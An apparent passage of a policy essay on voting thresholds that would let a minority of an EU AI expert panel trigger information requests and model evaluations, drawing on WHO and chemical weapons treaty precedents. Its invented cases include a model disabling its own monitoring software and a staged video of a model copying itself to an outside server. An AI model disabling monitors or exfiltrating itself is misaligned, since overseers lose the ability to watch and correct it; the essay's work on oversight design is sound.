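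Waiting risked a missed warning, but it is hard to say how much harm the week's delay did. The Health Foundation's *WHO declares public health emergency of international concern* (2020) records that the committee still believed on 30 January that strong measures could interrupt the spread of the virus. An independent review in 2021 concluded that the declaration could have come at the first meeting. It also found that many governments did little for weeks after the declaration, so an earlier one would probably have helped only if they had acted on it.

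Some members had also been unhappy that they could only recommend a global emergency or nothing, and the committee suggested that the WHO consider an intermediate level of alert. A member who thinks a situation is worrying but unproven has to choose one or the other, and many members may have been in that position when the committee split nearly evenly.

In July 2022 Tedros faced a similar choice about mpox, a viral disease then spreading in countries where it had rarely appeared. Nine members of the committee opposed declaring an emergency and six supported it. He declared one anyway, becoming the first Director-General to go against the committee's majority. More than 16,000 people in 75 countries and territories had caught the disease by then, but only five had died.

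This time he risked a false alarm, which could have made governments take the next declaration less seriously, much as nurses respond more slowly after repeated needless alarms. It could also have increased the stigma facing gay and bisexual men, among whom most of the cases had occurred. Reported cases began to fall within weeks, and the emergency ended the following May. The decline doesn't settle who was right, because vaccination and changes in behaviour would have slowed the outbreak somewhat without a declaration.

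A one-third rule would have triggered an alarm both times, since nearly half of the coronavirus committee and six of the 15 members (40%) of the other committee favored one. Under the WHO's rule, the official raised no alarm when the coronavirus committee split almost evenly, but raised one when a clear majority of the other committee opposed it. He may have judged each case sensibly on its facts, or he may have learned from the first. Either way, nobody could have predicted his decisions from the votes alone.

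Giving one person the decision allows quick action on a minority's warning, and the public knows whom to blame. But the minority has no power of its own. If the Director-General had sided with the nine, the six could have done nothing more. He also depends on governments for money, information and access to outbreaks, which gives him reasons to hesitate unrelated to the disease.

### A request that stands unless three quarters object

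The Chemical Weapons Convention bans countries from making, keeping or using chemical weapons. Its members declare their relevant chemical plants, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely visit them. Challenge inspections are for places a country may be hiding.

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request an inspection at any location on another member's territory. The request must include the information that raised the suspicion. The Director-General of the OPCW checks that it meets the formal requirements and then starts preparing the inspection at once. The suspected country may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team arrives, and it can't refuse the inspection, although it may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

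The OPCW's 41-country Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and can do so only if three quarters of all its members agree that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the treaty's scope. Neither the country making the request nor the country it suspects may vote.

Under this rule, not voting helps an inspection go ahead. Blocking it takes three quarters of the Council's 41 members, or 31 votes, so if neither country in the dispute sits on the Council, any 11 members can save the inspection by abstaining or staying away. If both countries sit on it, opponents still need 31 votes but only 39 members can vote, so nine are enough. A government that wants the inspection but doesn't want to offend the suspected country can therefore choose not to vote. *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) explains that the Council's other decisions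 on matters of substance need two thirds of all members. If an inspection needed approval under that rule, it would take 28 votes in favour, and not voting would help to prevent it.

Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, completed in 1996, any member can also ask for an inspection, but at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council must vote to approve it.

| | Chemical weapons | Nuclear tests |
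|---|---|---|
| Council members | 41 | 51 |
| Votes that settle the matter | 31 to stop an inspection | 30 to start one |
| Smallest group on the council that can secure an inspection | 11 | 30 |
| Effect of an abstention | Helps the inspection | Hurts the inspection |
| Same group on a panel of 60 | 16 | 36 |

The figures for chemical weapons assume that neither country in the dispute sits on the Council. In the earlier example, 20 members of an AI panel want an inquiry, 15 oppose it and 25 are unsure. The inquiry would go ahead under the chemical weapons rule, because stopping it would take 45 votes and only 15 members oppose it. It would fail under the test ban's rule because it would be 16 votes short.

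The test ban treaty also lets an inspection proceed unless the council blocks it, but only once the inspectors are at work. After they send their first progress report, the inspection continues unless a majority of all council members votes to end it. The negotiators made an inspection hard to start and even harder to stop partway, which limits the chance that a country under inspection persuades its allies to end it.

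It is impossible to tell from the two treaties' records which has the better rule. The test ban treaty has never entered into force, because several of the countries that must ratify it have not done so, and its council has therefore never voted on an inspection. The chemical weapons rule has been in force since 1997, but no country has used it.

### Why no country has demanded an inspection

The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (July 2025) stated that no member had ever requested a challenge inspection or used the convention's separate procedure for requesting an investigation into the alleged use of chemical weapons, and there is no sign that this has changed since. The Council has therefore never had to decide whether a request was abusive, so the three-quarters rule remains untested.

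The Arms Control Association noted around 2004 that no member had used the challenge procedure, even though members had accused each other of cheating both publicly and privately. The accusations continue. In November 2026, The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump should fund OPCW amid Iran chemical weapons threat* described the American government's view that Iran has a chemical weapons programme and that some Chinese research may be connected to such weapons.

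Some of the suspicions were justified. Syria joined the convention in 2013 but kept part of its arsenal and continued to use it. In *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Greengarden (2020) considered the possibility of a request after a 2018 attack on the town of Douma killed about 43 people and injured more than 500, and described this in the subtitle as "uncharted territory". Nobody made the request. Inspectors confirmed the discovery of dozens of undeclared Syrian weapons only in May 2026, after the government that hid them had fallen and its successor had begun to cooperate.

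A government may hold back from requesting an inspection because it would be accusing another country of a grave breach of international law, and that country could cut off trade or talks, or demand an inspection in return. Trapp, who worked for 13 years in senior positions at the OPCW, observes that the treaty leaves governments to weigh the political consequences of a formal procedure against those of a quiet approach. In its early years, when many members failed to meet administrative duties, the OPCW avoided the word "non-compliance" to avoid creating animosity.

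The accusing country also has to share its evidence. The best of it may come from a spy or an intercepted message, and the request could reveal the source. If the Council later decides that the country abused its right to request an inspection, the Council can consider making it pay towards the inspection.

An inspection that finds nothing could be worse than no inspection, because the suspected country could cite the inspectors' report as proof of its innocence. The country can negotiate over access for up to 108 hours after the team arrives, which may be long enough to move or destroy some of the evidence. This danger is greater with countries that are skilled at cheating, so the rule may be least useful against the countries it was meant for.

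Practical obstacles would make a quick inspection harder still. The OPCW reported that by May 2025 only 144 of its 193 members either required no visa or had issued or promised the two-year visas that inspectors need, and 51 had not named a point of entry. The organisation still trains its staff for challenge inspections, but it is now short of money. In November 2026 the United States had paid only about a fifth of the $17 million it owed for the year, and the OPCW risked having to cancel inspections of all kinds. But these problems can't explain why no member requested a challenge inspection during the previous quarter of a century.

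Governments have mostly used other routes. The OPCW has sent special missions to Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Germany, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, some at the invitation of the country where the chemicals had been used. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Ukraine Urges Investigation into Alleged Russian Chemical Weapons Use* reports that Ukraine asked the Director-General to help set up an independent body to collect evidence and identify those responsible. Ukraine could have demanded an inspection inside Russia without anyone's support, but most of the evidence was on Ukrainian battlefields, so inspecting a Russian site might have revealed little.

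Members do use the convention's milder procedures. Any member can have the Council ask another for an explanation, and the other has ten days to reply. France and other countries made such a request on 5 March 2026, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). France wrote to the Council about it again on 4 May, 60 days later. At that point, the treaty lets a country with unresolved doubts ask for a special session of all the members. Requesting an explanation needs no more votes than a challenge inspection does, and it is easier to use because asking a question is less insulting than sending inspectors.

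The unused right may still do some good. A government that might have to admit inspectors at short notice has a reason not to build a secret factory, though nobody can count the factories that governments decided not to build. But the right evidently did not deter Syria, and deterrence depends on governments believing that someone would request an inspection, which becomes harder to believe each year that no one does.

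### What a request costs the person who makes it

The calculation of the best threshold assumed that a member who suspects danger votes accordingly. The chemical weapons treaty suggests a correction, because a member who has to come forward may lose something by doing so. Suppose she gains b if the suspicion proves right and loses c if it proves wrong. She will come forward only if the chance of danger is greater than

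c / (b + c).

In the earlier middle estimate, a missed warning was about 45 times as bad for the regulator and the public as a needless request for information, so a request is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 1 in 46, or about 2%. But an expert who would lose as much from being wrong as she would gain from being right will wait until the chance reaches 50%. If she would lose three times as much as she would gain, for example because a company would stop giving her access to its models, she will wait until it reaches 75%.

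Lowering the number of signatures doesn't close this gap and may widen it. An expert who makes a request alone takes all the blame if it fails, while 20 who sign together share it. A single country that demands an inspection is just as exposed, as is a committee member who insists on a full meeting about a colleague's experiment. But 20 people are also harder to assemble than one, so a higher threshold won't necessarily produce more warnings. A drafter therefore can't estimate the number of requests from the threshold alone.

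The personal risk of complaining also affects which requests get made. People with the least to lose will complain most, and they are not necessarily the best informed. On an AI panel, an expert who recently worked inside a company may understand its models best and have the most to lose by offending it. A rival's ally, or someone who opposes every new model on principle, could sign a request at little personal risk. A threshold of one or two would let those members start an investigation without making the well-informed but vulnerable expert any more likely to request one.

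The drug advisers' position is easier because nobody has to volunteer an objection. The FDA asks all of them the same question and they vote together, so a member with doubts only has to answer. An adviser who votes no may still annoy a company, but she hasn't singled it out. Members split evenly in five of the votes that Daval and colleagues examined, and a large minority openly disagreed in others, such as the vote on volanesorsen. Members of a panel that waits for someone to object may have just as many doubts but never express them.

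## Writing a minority trigger for an AI panel

On a panel of 60, 13 members should be able to get a company's documents and 24 should be able to get its model tested. Keeping a model off the market should require at least a majority of the panel and a decision by the regulator. No existing body seems to combine thresholds in this way. These numbers are based on the earlier rough estimates of costs and error rates, so a drafter with better figures should change them.

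| Step | Share of members | Of 60 | What the regulator must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written concern | One eighth | 8 | Reply with reasons within two weeks |
| Request for information | More than a fifth | 13 | Tell the company to keep its records, then demand the documents |
| Evaluation | Two fifths | 24 | Test the model |
| Temporary hold | More than half | 31 | Decide within five days whether to stop wider release for 30 days |
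| Restriction | Two thirds | 40 | Decide whether to restrict the model |

### How many members, and out of whom

Eight members are enough to trigger a written reply because a reply costs only about €20,000. On the patchy panel, where few members can see a danger, about a quarter of safe models would be wrongly suspected by at least eight members. With 24 releases a year, one in five of them dangerous, that means about five needless replies, compared with 14 if the threshold were five members.

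For a request for information on that panel, the formula gave a threshold of 13 members, which is also the smallest number above a fifth of 60. Up to a fifth of the EU panel can come from outside the EU and its three partner countries. The Future of Life Institute liked that European experts would have the casting vote under a simple majority, and a threshold above a fifth would still stop experts from elsewhere from acting alone. If members tend to make the same mistakes, 13 of them would back requests about roughly 14% of safe models. The result would be just under three needless requests a year, which would take up about 40 of the evaluation unit's 1,600 person-weeks.

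Members vote on an evaluation after the company has answered, so they should judge better. Suppose the documents raise a member's chance of recognising a dangerous model from 40% to 80%, while the chance of suspecting a safe one stays at 10%. If one model in five is dangerous, the formula then gives a threshold of 25 votes for any cost ratio between 8 and 277. The design uses 24 so that two like-minded groups of 12 can trigger an evaluation together.

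The formula gives a threshold of only 31 votes for a restriction if members judge independently, are right 90% of the time after an evaluation and start from even odds that the model is dangerous. The design requires 40 because experts who have all read the same evaluation can make the same mistake. If the members form five groups of 12 and each group votes together, it takes four groups to reach 40.

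The threshold should be a share of all members, who can sign over two weeks instead of at a meeting. Counting only those present would let a faction act when attendance is low. If 30 of the 60 members came to a meeting, seven would be more than a fifth of those present.

There is a stronger case for counting only specialists, because a panel-wide threshold can miss a danger that few people understand. Suppose ten members are specialists who each notice the danger 90% of the time, and the other 50 each suspect any model 10% of the time, dangerous or not. A threshold of 13 would catch about 74% of dangerous models. Letting any four of the ten specialists trigger an investigation would catch nearly all of them and raise false alarms on only 1.3% of safe models.

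But somebody has to decide who the specialists are, and could use that power to keep out critics. The Future of Life Institute suggested a list of fields that the EU panel should cover, including training methods, model testing and cybersecurity. Members could register under these fields at the start of their term, before anyone knows which models will cause trouble, but a new danger might still fit none of them. The design counts all members equally and relies on the first step to help the specialists. In this example, more than 99% of dangerous models would attract the eight signatures needed for a reply, and the specialists could use that reply to win over a few colleagues.

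### What the request has to contain

A request should name the model and the harm it might cause, give the facts that raised the suspicion, and describe the documents that would confirm or dispel it. The last requirement does most to prevent fishing expeditions, because members who can't say what evidence would change their minds have no real question to investigate.

A higher standard, such as proof that the danger is likely, would block worthwhile requests. A request is worthwhile even at a 2% chance of danger, and members who have seen only public information can rarely show that the chance is much higher.

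Under this design, the regulator checking a request can ask for clarification only once, and can reject the request only if a required item is missing. If the regulator could call a request incomplete as often as it liked, as the AI Office can now, a deadline would do little to prevent delay.

The Future of Life Institute wanted the panel to consult civil society, academics and industry when preparing an alert. Consultation would probably improve the evidence, but it would take time and warn the company, so it fits better after the regulator has told the company to keep its records.

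### What the request should compel

Oversight boards vary widely in how much they can compel. Schuett's *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* gives the examples of Meta's Oversight Board, which makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, and a Microsoft committee that only advises the company's leaders. An AI panel can have binding power over the less burdensome steps and only advise on the more burdensome ones.

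If the worried members are entitled only to a reply, they learn no new facts unless the regulator offers some. A right to documents gives them facts, at about €150,000 per request. An evaluation to check the company's account costs another €500,000. A hold on release is much more serious because it harms the company even if the model is safe. A mistaken 30-day hold on a leading model could cost €250 million, about as much as 1,700 needless document requests.

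Some power to hold a release is still necessary, since an investigation is of little use if the company publishes the model's weights halfway through. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would let the head of its technical body tighten limits on AI training immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it. Under the design here, a hold likewise ends after 30 days unless the regulator renews it with reasons, and it does not affect existing customers.

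### When the majority objects

The design lets two thirds of the members stop a request within five days if it lacks a required item or the company has already answered it. This allows the panel to reject a request that merely repeats an old one. The threshold is higher than an ordinary majority because letting a majority cancel requests would turn the minority trigger back into majority rule. Absences and abstentions count in the request's favour, as they do under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

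On a panel of 60 members, stopping a request takes 40 votes. If 13 members have signed the request, the other 47 can stop it only if at least 40 of them vote to. If 24 members want an evaluation, the remaining 36 are too few to stop it unless some supporters change their minds. Once an inquiry has begun, the majority should be able to end it only because something new has come up, as Justice Harlan argued at the US Supreme Court.

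### Publicity and trade secrets

Within a month of each request, the regulator should publish the kind of danger suspected, its answer, and how many members were in favour, against or unsure. It should withhold the names of the company and the model until it closes the case. Readers will sometimes guess the names because there are so few frontier developers, but a guess does less damage than an official accusation.

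The EU's rule lets only three members see a company's documents. This protects secrets well, but the other 57 would have to vote on an evaluation without the evidence. The design keeps the originals with three members, who write a summary for the whole panel, and the regulator removes trade secrets from that summary. The Future of Life Institute proposed that access last for the length of the task plus 30 days, which would give the three members time to answer their colleagues' questions.

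The design gives the signatories' names only to the regulator and the panel's secretariat. The regulator needs them to check for conflicts of interest and to judge how much the signatories know about the danger. The company doesn't need them, and might punish the signatories if it had them.

Signatories' names can still leak. Scher and colleagues would protect whistleblowers with anonymous reporting channels, a ban on retaliation such as dismissal or blacklisting, and a rule that cancels any contract term meant to silence them. Panel members need a narrower protection, which should require a company to give the regulator its reasons if it cuts off a signatory's research funding or access to its models within a year.

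### Safeguards and the signs that they are failing

Capping the number of requests per company would limit repeat requests, but it can also protect a guilty company, because its friends could use up the cap with trivial requests. Scher and colleagues apply such a cap to countries, allowing at most 20 special inspections a year in each one's territory.

Rationing signatures is safer. If each member can sign three requests for information a year, the panel has 180 signatures, enough for 13 requests. These would take about 12% of the evaluation unit's time. A faction of 20 could make only four requests. Signatures on a request that leads to an evaluation should not count towards the limit.

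| Safeguard | What it guards against | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Three signatures a year per member | Repeat requests | The same ten people sign most requests, or most requests concern one company |
| New declaration of interests before signing | Rivals and their allies | Outsiders discover an interest that the secretariat missed |
| Names known to the regulator | Careless support | Signatories can't explain the request when officials ask |
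| One clarification, then a two-week deadline | Delay | The typical reply takes more than two weeks |
| Published refusals | Quiet burial | Refusals repeat the same wording |
| Protection from retaliation | Fear of signing | Members say in a secret survey that they held back |

The share of requests that turn out to be justified is a poor guide to whether the threshold is right, because there will be too few requests. If the panel made five a year and none was justified in three years, the true rate could still be as high as 18%. A yearly secret survey would be more informative. Members could be asked whether they had ever suspected a model but not signed a request, and why they had not signed. If nobody uses the right to request an investigation, the answers would also help show whether members see no danger or are afraid to say so.

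### The design in three invented cases

In the first case, a company is about to release a model that has so far been available only to selected customers. Fifteen cybersecurity specialists on the panel correctly notice that the model sometimes switches off the software meant to monitor it. Ten members disagree and 35 are unsure.

Under today's EU rule, the 15 specialists can draft an alert and ask for a hearing, but they are five members short of a request for information and 16 short of an alert. Nobody has to investigate unless the AI Office acts on its own. Under the design, the company must keep its records and hand over the relevant ones. If the records show that the model did the same thing in internal tests, and 14 of the unsure members join the specialists, the 29 of them can trigger an evaluation. The whole inquiry would cost about €650,000.

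The design could still fail to stop this danger. The 29 are two votes short of a hold, so the company could release the model while the tests are running, unless the regulator steps in. If the documents had persuaded only eight members, the specialists would have been one vote short of triggering an evaluation.

In the second case, a video in which a model seems to copy itself to an outside server alarms 22 members. The company's records show that the people who made the video had given the model the passwords and told it what to do. Support falls to six and the inquiry ends. It has cost €150,000 directly and, by the earlier middle estimate, about €2 million in lost credibility.

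The current rule might not have prevented this mistake. Twenty-two members are more than a third of the panel, so they could have asked for the same documents if one of them was already the rapporteur for a suitable task. The AI Office might have refused, which would have saved money in this case, but a similar refusal in the first case would have left the danger hidden.

In the third case, 20 members campaign against one company. Four of them have close relatives who work for a rival, so the secretariat excludes them from votes about this company. Under the design, they also don't count toward the total, because otherwise they would count as votes against. That leaves 56 members, of whom 12 can request information and 23 can trigger an evaluation. The remaining 16 campaigners can make four requests a year but can't get an evaluation without votes from other members.

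If all four requests are groundless, they cost €600,000 directly and perhaps €8 million in credibility. The €8 million is probably too high, because officials would know who had signed and would soon discount requests from those signers. Under the middle estimates, a request about a dangerous model is worth about €100 million, so catching one such model every 11 years would cover the cost of a campaign of this size every year.

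| Case | Today's EU rule | The design |
|---|---|---|
| 15 specialists see a real danger | No right to documents or an alert | Documents, then an evaluation |
| 22 members back a mistaken scare | Documents, if there is a rapporteur and the AI Office agrees | Documents, then the inquiry ends |
| 20 members campaign against one company | The same, with no limit on repeats | Up to four requests a year, but no evaluation |

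Today's rule is better at stopping the campaign because the AI Office can refuse every request. The faction would also fall below 20 if the four members with relatives at the rival stood aside. The European Commission's regulation requires members to declare relatives' interests and the secretariat to manage conflicts, but it doesn't specify when a member must stand aside.

### What the EU panel could do without an amendment

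The panel's own rules can't lower the voting threshold for an alert, because Article 18 requires "at least" a simple majority. They can still give a minority considerable power in other ways.

The most useful change would be to let a minority publish an opinion. The European Commission's regulation sets a threshold for alerts but none for opinions and recommendations. The panel could let 13 members send the AI Office an opinion marked as a minority view, and the secretariat would normally have to publish it without confidential material. The AI Office would not have to answer, and it might object that the opinion was effectively an alert.

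The rules could also require a vote within ten days whenever 13 members have drafted an alert. Unsure members could still defeat the alert by abstaining, but they couldn't prevent the vote. The rules could let a losing minority attach its reasons to the record.

The Commission could also help by appointing a rapporteur for each main area of risk before a crisis, so that twenty members would have somebody to make their request. The regulation allows this, and members may volunteer.

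National market surveillance authorities, which police AI products, offer a narrower route, open only when an authority wants help with its own work. If an authority asks the panel for help and the AI Office agrees that the help is necessary and proportionate, the Commission must appoint a rapporteur and two contributors. Twenty panel members could then authorise the rapporteur to seek any documents the task required.

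The panel should also decide who can withdraw an alert. The AI Office must provide a system for the panel to correct or withdraw alerts, and withdrawing a mistaken alert quickly would limit the damage. The rules should let a majority withdraw an alert only after hearing from the members who proposed it.

All these rules would need the agreement of the secretariat and a majority of the panel, which must review its rules at least every two years. According to Uuk, two of the AI Act's other bodies, the Advisory Forum and the AI Board, approved rules of procedure in November 2026.

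### Changing the regulation

Only the Commission can amend the regulation, and a committee of member states' representatives would probably give an opinion first, as it did on the original. In the text, the Commission promises to evaluate the maximum size of the panel and consider changing it in "a possible review", which would be a natural time to make other amendments.

The most valuable amendment would change Article 15 to let any member request information with the support of more than a fifth of the panel, whether or not that member is already a rapporteur. In Article 16, "may" should become "shall", so that the AI Office has to prepare the request once it finds the request necessary and proportionate. The Commission could not remove that test by amending these articles, because the test comes from the AI Act itself.

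Article 18 could keep its majority requirement for qualified alerts and add a minority notice, a separate document requiring a reasoned reply. This would be easier to defend than lowering the threshold for alerts, since a company would still face a qualified alert only if most of the panel supported it. An automatic hold on a model would be a much bigger change and would probably require an amendment to the Act.

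In the best-known published proposal on the threshold, the Future of Life Institute did not call for a threshold lower than the simple majority that the Commission adopted. Uuk's summary of the November 2026 open letter to EU leaders mentions no change to the panel's voting rules.

### When the members are governments

Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board that would evaluate AI models before release. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed the idea with other G7 countries in September, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). The open letter asks the EU to support it. On 3 December Solomon was still saying something needed to be set up very quickly, according to Karadeglija's *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* (2026). Canada doesn't seem to have published a voting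 rule for the board.

Prime Minister Mark Carney has compared the proposed board to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators and decides by consensus. If the board copied that rule, one government could block an evaluation. This is a real possibility, because the United States was rejecting any push to regulate AI on the day Canada and 19 other countries called for stronger oversight, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI as Yoshua Bengio addresses UN council* (2026).

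The Chemical Weapons Convention's rule would work better. Suppose the seven G7 countries ran the board, stopping an evaluation required votes from three quarters of them, and the company's home country could not vote. Three quarters of seven rounds up to six, so all six other countries would have to vote to stop it. The evaluation would go ahead if even one of them supported it or stayed away.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI, chose the opposite rule. Their treaty would halt progress towards AI much more capable than people. Any member country could request a challenge inspection of a suspected site, but the treaty's Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would have to approve it by consensus. They say they modelled the inspections on the chemical weapons treaty,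 but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless that treaty's own council stops it.

Under the draft's rule, China and the United States could each veto an inspection on their own soil. Barring the suspected country from voting would remove this veto, but on a council of two it would also let each country inspect the other whenever it liked. The two governments might refuse to sign a treaty that allowed this. The draft partly makes up for the veto by letting each country use its own intelligence services. It also requires inspectors from both countries to approve larger training runs, so either country can stop a run that the other has declared. A secret project is harder to stop, because the country hosting it can block the inspection.

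The draft does better on speed. A country asked about its compliance must acknowledge the question within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the chemical weapons treaty allows. Scher and colleagues chose the shorter deadline because AI can change quickly.

The threshold formula can't be applied directly to a board of governments, because governments also vote according to their alliances and commercial interests. One solution is to separate the people who find the facts from those who decide what to do. The consultancy Eurasia Group proposed a "Geotechnology Stability Board" alongside a separate global scientific panel to assess the risks. If a minority of such a panel could trigger an evaluation, governments would still decide how to respond to the findings but couldn't block the evaluation itself.

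### Would anyone listen to a minority?

A warning from 15 of 60 experts will, and should, carry less weight than one from 40. A company's lawyers will point to the 45 who didn't sign. The warning will also give officials less political cover for a difficult case, and no drafting can fully prevent this.

Reporting the votes in full would help the regulator, which today hears nothing when an alert falls short. It could then distinguish a vote of 15 in favour, ten against and 35 unsure from one of 15 in favour and 45 against. If it also knew that 12 of the 15 specialise in the danger concerned, it might reasonably take them more seriously than a larger group of generalists. Giving minority notices a different name would protect the standing of full alerts.

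The minority also needs its signatures only to obtain the documents. If the documents and test results then don't persuade people, the inquiry should end.

### If the regulator can already act

The other serious objection is that the AI Office can act without waiting for the panel, as it did in October 2026 when it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic. Informal cooperation with panel members is quicker than collecting signatures, and the AI Office could become less willing to cooperate if members had a formal right to compel it to act.

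But by October both companies had disclosed their incidents and the story had made headlines around the world. A trigger is meant for cases that only a few specialists have noticed, at a time when a small office is busy with other work. The Commission may also have diplomatic reasons to hesitate. It has been trying to win American support for a global AI agreement, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, and most of the leading AI companies are American.

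Nobody knows how often the AI Office would refuse a well-founded request from a minority. If it never refuses, the trigger will impose little burden, because members will rarely need to use it. The trigger is meant for cases where the office does refuse, and the published refusals would show how many there are.
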